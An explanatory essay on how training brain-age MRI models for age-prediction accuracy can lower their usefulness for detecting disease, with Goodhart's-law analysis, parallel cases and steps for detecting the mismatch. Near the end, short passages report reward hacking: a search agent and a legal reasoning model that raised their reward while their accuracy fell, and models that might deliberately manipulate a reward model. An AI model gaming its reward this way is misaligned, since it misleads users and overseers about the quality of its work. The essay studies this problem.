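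Suppose that dementia begins when a brain has deteriorated to the level of a typical 90-year-old's. The third woman's brain ages at the normal rate, but it has always looked seven years older than she is, so she reaches that level at 83. Her gap would be a useful warning even though she is ageing normally. The same is true of the woman with the head injury.

Several studies that followed people over time support this defence. At the Amsterdam memory clinic, each additional year of gap was associated with a 6% higher rate of progression to dementia. *Regional brain aging signatures predict mortality through neurovascular immune mechanisms* followed 1,240 people for a median of 8.75 years. The 120 who died had a mean gap of 5.1 years at the start, compared with 0.6 for the survivors. Individual gaps varied by about 9 years around these means, so the two groups overlapped heavily.

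*Development and Validation of a Brain Aging Biomarker* reports that larger gaps predicted cognitive decline in people with normal cognition and in people with mild impairment. The result for people with normal cognition is fragile, because only 12 of the 281 declined.

The gap can also predict how some symptoms progress but not others. In *Brain age gap as predictor of disease progression in Parkinson’s disease*, patients with larger gaps had worse movement symptoms at the first scan. Their thinking then declined faster than in patients with smaller gaps, but their movement symptoms did not worsen any faster.

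None of these forecasts shows why the gap was large. Some participants may already have had early, undiagnosed disease that was enlarging their gap and would soon cause symptoms. Lifelong differences and faster decline can also occur in the same people. *Brain-age in midlife is associated with accelerated biological aging and cognitive decline* (Elliott, Belsky and colleagues, 2019) reports these associations in a group with records going back to birth. But Vidal-Piñeiro and colleagues point out that the members with older-looking brains already had poorer cognitive function and brain health at age three.

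### Comparing a person with their own earlier scan

Subtracting a person's earlier gap from their later one cancels out any lifelong difference. *Rate of brain aging associates with future executive function*, by Cheng, Yue and colleagues, did this for 81 healthy older people in Singapore. The gap at the first scan did not reliably predict decline in executive function (abilities such as planning and switching between tasks) once the researchers corrected for testing several abilities. The early rate of change in the gap did predict it (standardised coefficient −0.38, corrected p = 0.01), and also predicted decline after the period in which they measured the gap.

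The association was reversed in children, and those whose gaps rose faster between about ages four and seven later did better on a test of inhibition, the ability to hold back an automatic response. An older-looking brain at that age probably means faster development, so even an accurate measure of the pace of brain change doesn't always measure harm.

A single scan does contain some information about the pace of ageing. *DunedinPACNI estimates the longitudinal Pace of Aging from a single brain image* describes a measure that was designed to estimate pace directly and that predicted faster shrinkage of the hippocampus.

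### Worse at which job?

The "real purpose" of a brain-age model could be to detect a disease someone already has, to predict a future one, or to measure how fast a brain is changing, which a trial of an anti-ageing drug would need to do. The best model for one of these purposes may not be the best for another.

In Dörfel and colleagues' study, the brainage package separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people best. Among the patients, DeepBrainNet's gap best predicted later memory decline, with an absolute correlation of 0.40. When the researchers used the change in each person's gap over four years, pyment did best, as the only package whose changes tracked both memory decline and loss of grey matter in all three groups. Pyment also predicted age most accurately once its constant error was removed, yet it was only average at separating Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. With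 six packages, some of these differences may be due to chance, but these results give a developer who wants to monitor patients no reason to give up accuracy.

In the UK Biobank penalty experiment, Schulz and colleagues' heavily penalised model relied more on total grey-matter volume, which differs between people partly because some have always had larger brains. The model could therefore be better at detecting depression but worse at measuring the pace of ageing. Cohen's d can't show whether it measures the pace of ageing worse, because patients like the second and third women would raise d just as much as patients like the first.

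## What kind of objective misspecification is this?

Researchers train the model in the same way whatever job a clinic wants it to do. Training minimizes a loss, L, while a utility, U, measures how well the model does its real job. For a brain-age model, L might be the squared error on healthy people, and U might be Cohen's d between patients and controls. A training step is harmful when it lowers both L and U.

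Most training procedures take small steps against the gradient ∇L, the direction in which L rises fastest. If θ stands for the model's weights and η for the step size, each step is

new θ = θ − η∇L

and for a small step

change in L ≈ −η (∇L · ∇L)
change in U ≈ −η (∇U · ∇L)

L falls at every training step until ∇L reaches zero. U also falls at any step where ∇U · ∇L is positive. A small step in the opposite direction would then have made the age predictions worse and the detection better. This can't be checked during training, because calculating ∇U requires data from patients and the reference cohort includes no patients.

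### Why accuracy and usefulness part late

Early in training, almost anything a model learns about ageing helps it both predict age and detect disease. In the two-feature model, where disease affects only the noisier feature, gradient descent from zero weights learns that higher values of both features mean an older brain, which is enough to detect the disease. It learns this more than five times as fast as it learns how to weigh one feature against the other. Learning the relative weights makes the model rely more on the stable feature, which makes age predictions better and detection worse.

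With the original numbers, when the model has learned 90% of the common part, it has learned only a third of the difference between the weights. At that point the corrected MAE is 2.3 years and d is 0.74. Training to completion improves the MAE to 2.1 years but reduces d to 0.45.

The last gains in accuracy sacrifice the most usefulness relative to their size. At the minimum of L, the gradient of L is zero but the gradient of U usually isn't, so moving the weights a short distance ε from the minimum raises L in proportion to ε² but changes U in proportion to ε. In the example, raising the MAE by about 7% increases d by about 65%. A developer who trains until the benchmark stops improving may therefore give up a lot of usefulness for a gain in accuracy too small to notice.

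### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone relies on them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. For brain age, the measure is accuracy, the goal is usefulness, and the options are the models a developer could train.

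Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. If the measure equals the goal plus random noise, choosing the option with the highest measure also selects for lucky noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get a team that is worse than its height suggests. But it will still be better than a team picked at random. For a goal G and noise that both follow bell curves, with the noise averaging zero, the expected goal at a measured value m is

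E[G | m] = E[G] + (m − E[G]) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

The last factor is never negative, so a higher measure never predicts a worse result. Regressional Goodhart can explain why the most accurate of several brain-age packages is often not the best detector. It can't explain why making one model less accurate improved detection. (The shape of the noise matters here. According to El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, noise with heavier tails than the goal can make the two negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options.)

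Extremal Goodhart fits the deliberate experiments better. It occurs when selecting hard on a measure leads to a region where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Among models that barely predict age, those with higher accuracy are better at detection, but this relationship reverses at some point before accuracy becomes perfect. Bashyam and colleagues' three saved copies and Schulz and colleagues' ridge models both show this pattern.

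Causal Goodhart applies in part. It occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal, like a teacher who improves test scores by altering them. Accuracy and detection may be correlated across models because both depend on how well a model captures anatomy. But a developer who adds a very stable feature improves the model's accuracy without making it capture anything more about disease.

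Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that exploits the measure for its own goals, and a brain-age model is not such an agent. It cannot influence the scans it receives or the score it gets. Researchers could game the benchmark, for instance by testing on a narrow age range to get a small MAE, but the trade-off would exist even if nobody did.

In brain age, L and U are both calculated from the error in predicted age, which none of these definitions requires. Training therefore directly penalises the quantity clinicians read, and perfect accuracy for everyone, including patients, would leave U at zero.

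### A language model optimised against a learned reward

AI developers often train a language model to produce answers that people prefer. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human preferences, and then optimise the language model to score highly on the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far.

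"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the paper used these labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. It then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

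The proxy's score kept rising, but true quality rose and then fell. For best-of-n, true quality relative to the starting model followed

R = s(α − βs)

where s is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from the starting model's, and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. Quality peaks at s = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone, and beyond it the optimised model is worse than the one the developers started with. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

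Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, because regressional Goodhart alone can't produce a fall. For example, longer answers may be better within the range the reward model was trained on, so it scores length highly even where extra length no longer helps.

An imperfect proxy can still be safe. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is always too high by the same amount. It ranks answers exactly as true quality does, so optimising for it does no harm. The brainage package's 11-year underestimate is harmless to Cohen's d for the same reason.

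In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much more optimisation extra preference data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best true quality they could reach grew roughly with √(log M), a formula they also derived from theory. It fitted the smallest proxy's results with an R² of 0.992, but log M fitted almost as well (0.990).

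√(log M) grows very slowly, rising by only 40% as the number of comparisons, M, goes from 600 to 300,000. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the KL divergence grow roughly with log M, because a larger divergence risks over-optimisation. Both studies used a model's score as the measure of true quality, so neither tested whether that score matches what people want.

The problem in this case is mainly too much optimisation. The proxy is imperfect, but a moderate amount of optimisation for it improves the language model, and a developer who stopped when that improvement peaked would have little reason to be dissatisfied.

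### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs and use an algorithm to find them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year from insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically selected patients for extra care if their predicted cost was above the 97th percentile.

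The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, but they understated how ill Black patients were. Among the top 5% by risk score, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The predictions missed this difference because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to unequal access to care and to how the health system treats Black patients.

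They then trained three algorithms in the same way, each to predict a different quantity, called its label. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
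| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first algorithm and the last, even though each did best on its own label and all three would have looked reasonable on an ordinary accuracy test.

The fault here is in the label. Obermeyer's group worked with the manufacturer to replace the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, leaving the patients, predictors and training process unchanged. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients' excess of chronic conditions fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758 in a national dataset of 3.7 million people. Weaker optimisation would not have done this, because the model would still have been predicting cost, only less accurately. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that bias from a mismeasured label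 is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias.

Extra information can make a model worse at its real purpose when the label is faulty. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that a developer should leave out a feature if, given the other features, it is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Their proof assumes that the model's prediction is linear in that feature. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives where police make more arrests. That person has probably committed fewer offences, yet is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

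Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic records modelled on those of Obermeyer's patients. Whatever the size of the programme, a cost model with 150 predictors found fewer high-need patients than one with 128, which left out past costs and demographics. This resembles the two-feature model, in which adding another stable measurement improves the MAE and lowers d. The theorem doesn't apply directly to brain age, because it concerns people who use the prediction itself, whereas clinicians use the prediction's error.

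### Language models that predict words too well

People read unexpected words more slowly. Psycholinguists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal,

surprisal = −log P(word | preceding words)

and take the probability P from a language model. For years, models that were better at predicting the next word also gave surprisals that fitted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite for newer models.

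They tested 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on two sets of reading times. One set came from 181 people reading stories word by word, and the other from eye-tracking 10 people as they read newspaper editorials. Within every family, larger models predicted words better but reading times worse. The larger models were too good at predicting nouns, adjectives and names, so they underestimated how long people take to read those words.

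Between families, however, models that predicted words better could also predict reading times better. OPT models generally did better at both than GPT-2 models of similar size. As with brain age, whether a gain in accuracy helps or hurts users can depend on its source.

In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), Oh and Schuler tested copies of eight models saved at points during training. For most of them, the fit to reading times improved until the model had trained on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), less than 1% of the eventual total of about 300 billion, and then declined. Much smaller models never became accurate enough to pass a peak, and among them better word prediction still meant a better fit. No brain-age study has traced the rise and fall in such detail.

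Later work supports the finding but hasn't settled its cause. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out data leakage, in which large models had already seen the test texts in training. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the result from reading times to brain activity. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that models predict reading times best when their predictions resemble those of simple statistics on short word sequences, and notes that researchers still don't fully understand the decline.

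The fault in this case lies in how the output is used. Developers trained these models to predict text, which the larger ones do better, but psycholinguists use the probabilities for a different purpose. The models may still contain what psycholinguists need, since *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) reports that surprisal computed from a model's inner layers can fit reading times better than surprisal from its final layer.

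### Is brain age a sound model put to the wrong use?

Someone could defend brain-age models in the same way. On this view, there is nothing wrong with the objective, because the model predicts age well and clinicians who want to detect disease should use something else.

But the same defence would apply to the health-care algorithm, since an insurer could properly use its predictions to plan a budget. Any mismatch between a label and a use can be blamed on either one. Where the fault lies depends on what the developers built the model for. Language models already had another purpose when psycholinguists began using them, but most brain-age models don't, because researchers developed the method to detect disease. The fault therefore lies in the choice of training target, which didn't match that purpose from the start.

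This fault differs from the one in the health-care algorithm, which used cost as a distorted measure of need. Here the label, chronological age, is already exact, so there is nothing in it to correct. The problem is that clinicians don't need to know it.

Training on age also made sense because ages are free and exact, healthy volunteers are much easier to find than patients, and one model can be tried on any disease. A defender could add that a general-purpose detector was never meant to be the best at detecting any particular illness. These are reasonable grounds for training on age, but not for ranking the resulting models by MAE.

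How hard a developer optimises and how clinicians read the output also matter, although less than the choice of target. Schulz and colleagues' heavier penalty improved detection for most conditions, and Hahn and colleagues' uncertainty adjustment improved it slightly, both without a new target. So the wrong target makes a trade-off possible, and these other two factors affect how large it is. It may be small, since most comparisons of different models found no trade-off.

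### From a predictor to a system that acts

The relationship between L and U holds for any model trained by small steps, including one that writes answers or searches the web. Early agreement between the score and the real goal is therefore no evidence that they will agree later. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward included separate points for searching a lot, producing citations and using the right format. Reward and accuracy rose together at first. Later the agent collected those points while the share of its answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

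The damage can be much greater in systems that act. A brain-age model has to work with whatever scans it receives, but a language model produces the outputs that the reward model scores, so optimisation can lead it to outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a legal reasoning model raised its reward while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, it got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Over-training a brain-age model on healthy people will usually, at worst, leave a clinic with an uninformative number, though in unlucky cases the brain-age gap can point in the wrong direction.

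The remedy may not carry over either. A heavy ridge penalty helped brain-age models because it changed the balance between features. When Gao and colleagues penalised their language model for moving away from its starting point, the penalty only had the effect of stopping training early, and didn't improve true quality at any given distance from that point. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that their formulas might fail for models that could. This problem, called adversarial Goodhart, doesn't arise in brain-age models, so research on them can't help with it.

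A model that only predicts can still affect the world once people rely on its predictions. The health-care algorithm predicted costs, but its predictions helped decide who received extra care, and that care changes the costs a later version would learn from. If clinics chose treatments by brain-age gap, their later scans would partly reflect those choices.

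## How can this kind of mismatch be detected before deployment?

A developer can detect the mismatch by scoring a series of models on both the benchmark and their intended task, then checking whether the two scores improve together. The task score usually requires patient data, and most of the difficulty comes from having too few patients. Of the seven steps below, only the last requires no patient data.

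### Step 1: write down the purpose

The model's purpose has to be specific enough to measure, which means specifying the people a clinic will scan and the decision that depends on the result. "Detecting disease" is too vague. For example, a memory clinic might want to choose which patients to send for an amyloid test. A suitable measure would then be the share of true cases whose brain-age gap is above a cutoff that only 5% of healthy people exceed.

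If gaps follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups, this share follows from Cohen's d. It is 13% for a d of 0.5 and 15% for a d of 0.6. A model with a d of 0.6 instead of 0.5 therefore detects about two more of every hundred true cases, with no more false alarms. The developer should decide at this point whether that gain is worthwhile, because the answer determines how many patients the later steps need.

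Writing the measure down first also stops a developer from picking whichever one makes the finished model look best, but the measure may still be the wrong one. The comparison of six public packages suggested that a model chosen for separating today's patients from controls may be a poor choice for tracking decline.

### Step 2: vary the training and plot both scores

The developer then trains a series of models that differ in only one respect, such as parameter count, amount of data, length of training or strength of the regularisation penalty, and plots each model's benchmark error against its purpose measure. If the penalty is being varied, it should be multiplied at each step, because the best values for age prediction and for detection were about a hundredfold apart in UK Biobank. Training several copies at each setting, with different random starts, shows how much of the curve is noise.

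If the purpose measure keeps improving until the error reaches its minimum, the benchmark is a reasonable guide for that setting. If the purpose measure peaks earlier, the developer should stop at the peak. If it stays flat as the error falls, the extra accuracy neither helps nor harms the model's real purpose.

A plot of clinical usefulness against age-prediction accuracy needs a separate line for each kind of model, because pooling them can hide a reversal that occurs within every kind. The plot doesn't explain why usefulness starts to fall, and the peak may occur at a different accuracy for depression than for dementia. If usefulness is still rising at the most accurate model tested, training on more data might still push accuracy past a peak.

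### When the benchmark score itself is misleading

The graph is only as good as its accuracy axis, and the usual accuracy scores for brain age can mislead in two ways.

The first problem is that mean absolute error (MAE) depends on the age range of the sample. De Lange and colleagues trained the same kind of model on 37,156 people aged 45 to 82 from UK Biobank and on 622 people aged 18 to 87 from Cam-CAN, a study in Cambridge. The UK Biobank model had the lower MAE, 4.14 years against 7.40, but its predictions correlated less strongly with chronological age, at 0.73 against 0.87. Guessing the average age for everyone would give an MAE of roughly 6 years in UK Biobank and 15 in Cam-CAN, so the UK Biobank model removes about a third of that error and the Cam-CAN model about half.

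A model's measured accuracy depends on who it is tested on. De Lange and colleagues applied one UK Biobank model to test groups with different age limits. Its average error was almost zero for people aged 45 to 82, but it underestimated the ages of those aged 65 to 82 by 6.4 years on average. Two accuracy scores are comparable only if they come from the same test group.

The second problem is age-bias correction. Butler, Chen and colleagues showed in *Statistical Pitfalls in Brain Age Analyses* that it inflates accuracy when researchers add the corrected gap back to chronological age, call the sum "corrected predicted age" and measure how well it predicts age. The sum already includes the age it is meant to predict. If scans carried no information about age, every corrected gap would be zero, and the corrected predicted age would equal the person's chronological age.

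For a linear model fitted by least squares, if r is the raw correlation between predicted and chronological age, Butler and colleagues' formula for the corrected correlation is

corrected r = 1 / √(1 + r²(1 − r²))

The formula's only information about the brain is r, so the correction can't reveal accuracy that the raw score doesn't show. The formula also never gives a value below 0.89. The table compares it with published results.

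| Data | Raw r | Corrected r, as reported | Corrected r, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example from Smith and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| UK Biobank (de Lange) | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Young people in Philadelphia (Butler) | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Cam-CAN (de Lange) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Researchers still report such gains as improvements. *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features* describes performance as better after correction, with r rising from 0.87 to 0.92, exactly the increase the formula gives. In *Benchmarking the generalizability of brain age models*, correction reduced the median MAE across models to 0.88 years, though the paper warns that the improvement may be artificial.

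The corrected score can even reverse the ranking of two models. In a group with UK Biobank's spread of ages, a least-squares model with an r of 0.73 has a corrected MAE of about 3.0 years, while a nearly useless model with an r of 0.3 has a lower corrected MAE of about 1.7 years.

This matters for step 2, because a heavy penalty shrinks predictions toward the mean age. The raw MAE then exaggerates the loss of accuracy, and the corrected MAE hides it. Dividing the predictions by the slope of the fitted line, as Snel and Schulz do, undoes the shrinkage and avoids both problems. After this rescaling, the two models have MAEs of about 5.7 and 19 years. This kind of correction slightly raises a good model's MAE, so a developer should be suspicious of a correction that lowers it.

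### Step 3: compare models on the same patients

Suppose a hospital has 95 patients and 95 controls, as in the Parkinson's comparison from UK Biobank. The standard error of d, meaning the typical size of the error that comes from having scanned these people and not others, is about

SE(d) = √[ (n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₂)) ]

For a d of 0.3, the standard error is 0.15. If a developer tests one model at this hospital and another at a second hospital of the same size, the standard error of the difference between their d values is √2 times as large, or 0.21. This comparison could not reliably detect a true difference of 0.1.

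Testing both models on the same people cancels much of this. A patient who happens to have an unusually thin cortex will have a large gap under either model. If the two models' gaps have a correlation of ρ within each group, then

SE(difference) ≈ √(2(1 − ρ)) × SE(d)

With ρ = 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.065, about a third of what it was with separate groups. The next table shows the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 at the 5% significance level, assuming an equal number of controls.

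| Comparison | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Separate people for each model | 3,140 per model |
| Same people, ρ = 0.90 | 314 |
| Same people, ρ = 0.98 | 63 |

So 95 patients may be enough to compare two settings of one model, but not two very different models, because their brain-age gaps agree less. Snel and Schulz's results fit this. When they evaluated a model on 84 multiple sclerosis patients, d varied by ±0.15 between repeated runs. The paired difference between two versions of the model varied by only ±0.03 when each was trained without a different tenth of the training set, and by ±0.06 when each was trained without a different half.

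A developer can draw patients and controls at random from the sample, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then calculate both models' d values on it and take the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives a 95% confidence interval. This interval accounts for random variation in who took part but not in training, so the developer still needs to train several copies of the model at each setting.

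Choosing the setting with the best result also tends to overstate how well it works. If ten settings were equally good, and each estimate of d had an independent error of 0.05, the highest estimate would still be about 0.08 above the average. Snel and Schulz therefore split their matched patients and controls into two halves, made all their choices on one half and reported results only from the other. Halving the 95 patients raises the standard error of d to about 0.21. A developer can recover some of the lost precision by swapping the halves, repeating the procedure and averaging the two results.

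None of this corrects for test patients who differ from the patients the model will be used on. Even a precise comparison in people with advanced Alzheimer's disease could lead a clinic that sees mild memory complaints to choose the wrong model.

### Step 4: test a quantity that should show no effect

A large d may come from something other than disease. For example, scans are blurred when patients have trouble lying still, and a model may mistake the blur for age. The developer can check by comparing the brain age gaps of healthy people who moved a lot during the scan with those of healthy people who did not. Any difference is unrelated to the disease.

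Butler and colleagues' data contain a failure of this kind. They trained a model on 317 young people without a history of mental illness and applied it to 862 who had one, all between 8 and 22 years old. Larger raw gaps went with worse performance on complex cognitive tasks (r = −0.30). Age explains this association, which could otherwise be mistaken for a finding about the brain. Older participants did better on the tasks and had smaller raw gaps, and the association vanished after age-bias correction (r = −0.01).

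Le, Kuplicki and colleagues (2018) studied the same kind of false positive with simulated data in *A Nonlinear Simulation Framework Supports Adjusting for Age When Analyzing BrainAGE*. In a simulation, researchers know which associations are real because they built them into the data.

The right quantity to test depends on the model's purpose. Birth weight is a good check for a model meant to measure the pace of ageing, but sensitivity to birth weight may be appropriate in a model meant to predict dementia.

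A change in training also needs a control. When Snel and Schulz removed selected people from the training set, they compared the results with those from removing the same number at random. Random removal of even half the training set left d for multiple sclerosis almost unchanged, at 0.65 against 0.67. Without that comparison, nobody could tell whether a gain came from the choice of people or from the smaller training set.

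A failed check is strong evidence of a problem. A passed one only rules out the explanation that the developer thought of.

### Step 5: compare with something simple

Accuracy and usefulness each need a baseline. The baseline for accuracy is the mean absolute error (MAE) from guessing the average age for everyone. The baseline for usefulness could be a single brain volume, measured in the same people and adjusted for age, sex and head size.

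In Dörfel and colleagues' comparison of six brain-age packages, plain grey-matter volume did at least as well as the best package. A developer who compared only the packages with each other would have missed this.

Losing to the baseline doesn't make a model worthless, because the two together may be better than either. If two measures have effect sizes d₁ and d₂ and a correlation of ρ within each group, and both follow bell curves, the best weighted sum has

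d = √[ (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²) ]

Grey-matter volume has a d of 1.01, and the brain-age gap from the best package has a d of 0.95. If the correlation between them were 0.6, their combined d would be 1.10. If it were 0.9, the combined d would be 1.01, so adding the brain-age gap to grey-matter volume would gain nothing.

The comparison doesn't show why a model performs worse than a single volume measurement. Training on age may have given the disease-related features too little weight, the scans may be noisy, or the disease may shrink the whole brain and leave little else to detect.

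### Step 6: find out which features carry the signal

SHAP values show which measurements influence predicted age, but a developer needs to know which ones produce the difference between patients and controls. In a linear model this has an exact answer. If the two groups have the same average age,

difference in mean gap = Σ wᵢ × (patients' mean xᵢ − controls' mean xᵢ)

and each term is one feature's contribution.

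In the two-feature model, the stable feature has 80% of the weight but contributes nothing to this sum. A developer who saw this would know that the model relied mainly on information that is useless to the clinic. The developer could also use the sum to find features whose negative weights reverse the disease's effect.

Neural networks don't compute their output as a simple sum, so researchers often use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. But different methods can highlight different parts of the same scan. *Anatomic Interpretability in Neuroimage Deep Learning* compares these methods using scans altered to enlarge the lateral ventricles, which grow with age. The researchers averaged the differences between the altered and original scans to map the change, then scored each method by how closely its saliency map matched that map.

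A good match shows that a method can locate a large, known change, but the method may still miss a subtle one, and the region it highlights may not be where disease affects the brain-age gap.

### Step 7: plant a known signal

The same method can test the brain-age model. A developer takes a healthy person's scan, adds a known amount of simulated damage, and runs both versions through the model. The increase in predicted age shows how strongly the model responds to the damage. Each person serves as their own control, so differences between people cancel out.

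Dividing the average response by the SD of healthy people's gaps gives an estimate of d without patient data. In the two-feature model, adding 6 years to the sensitive feature raises the most accurate model's prediction by 1.2 years. Its gaps have an SD of 2.7 years, so the estimate is 0.45. The heavily penalised model's prediction rises by 2.5 years and its gaps have an SD of 3.0 years, which gives an estimate of 0.81. Both estimates match the true values, so the test would have identified the heavily penalised model as the better detector even though it predicts age less accurately.

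*Simulating Longitudinal Brain MRIs with Known Volume Changes and Realistic Variations* describes Simul@trophy, a program that deforms a brain scan to shrink each region by an amount the researcher chooses. It can also vary the image's brightness and contrast, so a developer can check whether the model responds equally to the same shrinkage in scans that look different.

*A model of brain morphological changes related to aging and Alzheimer's disease* (2019) used simulated scans to check a method for telling changes due to ageing from those due to Alzheimer's. Simulated healthy ageing shrank the whole brain slightly, while simulated Alzheimer's caused stronger shrinkage, especially in the hippocampus and the temporal poles, at the front of the temporal lobes. The researchers produced both versions for every person. Comparing a brain-age model's predictions on the two versions would show directly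 whether it responds to the disease or only to ageing.

The best numerical example comes from software that measures cortical thickness. *Mitigating the Impact of MR Sequence Parameters* reports a test in which researchers thinned the cortex in 20 people's scans by up to 0.1 mm and compared the measured thinning with the true thinning. A slope of 1 between the two would be perfect.

| Method | Slope (95% CI) |
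|---|---|
| Original neural network | 0.94 (0.92–0.97) |
| Fine-tuned neural network | 0.83 (0.80–0.85) |
| FreeSurfer, using repeated scans | 0.72 (0.61–0.82) |
| SynthSeg | 0.70 (0.68–0.71) |
| FreeSurfer, one scan at a time | 0.57 (0.51–0.63) |

The paper aimed to make thickness estimates less dependent on scanner settings, and its fine-tuned network responded less to real thinning than the original did. That loss of sensitivity may be acceptable, but measuring it requires planting a signal. The slope also has to be divided by the spread in the estimates, because a method with a low slope and very little noise can detect thinning better than one with a high slope and a lot of noise.

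Testers can also plant a signal that the model should ignore. *Optimal Method for Fetal Brain Age Prediction Using Multiplanar Slices* describes shrinking whole images of fetal brains to between 50% and 90% of their size and predicting age again. Size is a legitimate sign of age in a fetus, but an adult brain-age model that responded strongly to the same shrinking would be treating a small head as a sign of an old brain.

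All these tests are limited because the developer decides what disease looks like. Real patients differ in where and how badly their brains are damaged, which widens the spread of their brain-age gaps and lowers d. A neural network may also react to traces of the editing software, so developers should run some scans through the software without adding damage. None of these studies was designed to test whether more accurate brain-age models respond less to simulated disease. That experiment would be cheap compared with recruiting patients, and it would test the trade-off for diseases that the two deliberate experiments left out.

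### When outcomes are rare or years away

When testing whether the brain-age gap predicts disease, the number of participants who fall ill matters more than the number scanned. The standard error of the log hazard ratio per SD of the gap is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of cases. In the Amsterdam study, only 39 patients with subjective decline developed dementia, so the standard error would be about 0.16. A study needs about 236 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% higher rate of disease per SD. If 2% of participants fall ill during follow-up, that requires nearly 12,000 participants.

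The best way to test a new model without waiting years for outcomes is to run it on old scans. Many cohort studies scanned people a decade or more ago and have recorded what happened to them afterwards. The drawback is that scanners and treatments have since changed.

Where no such records exist, a developer can still measure how reliable the gap is across repeated scans. *Linking Brain Age Gap to Mental and Physical Health* cites reliability values between 0.88 and 0.92 for its models over two years. An unreliable gap can't forecast anything well, so this test can rule out a model, but it can't show that a model is useful, because even a measure like head size is extremely reliable.

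With only a few dozen patients, a simpler measure than d may choose better models. Snel and Schulz compared selecting training participants to maximize d with selecting them to maximize the difference in mean gap. With 1,000 patients to learn from, selecting for d gave slightly better results on the other half of the patients. With 84, selecting for the difference in mean gap gave a d that was 0.04 to 0.08 higher, because the estimate of spread that d relies on was too noisy to be useful. However, the difference in mean gap is a poor measure for choosing among penalties or training times, because a model could score higher just by scaling up everyone's gap.

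A hospital can also run the model for a year or two, storing each patient's brain age gap without showing it to doctors, and then compare the gaps with later diagnoses. Because nobody acts on the gaps, they can't influence those diagnoses.

### General-purpose AI

Developers of general-purpose AI models face the same problem, but there is less agreement about what the models are for. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It has also tested whether models can do its own staff's work, which provides a measure of practical usefulness to compare with the index.

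*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. It scored each model by the share of requirements its work met, using the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

A later round tested the next versions of both and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the index.

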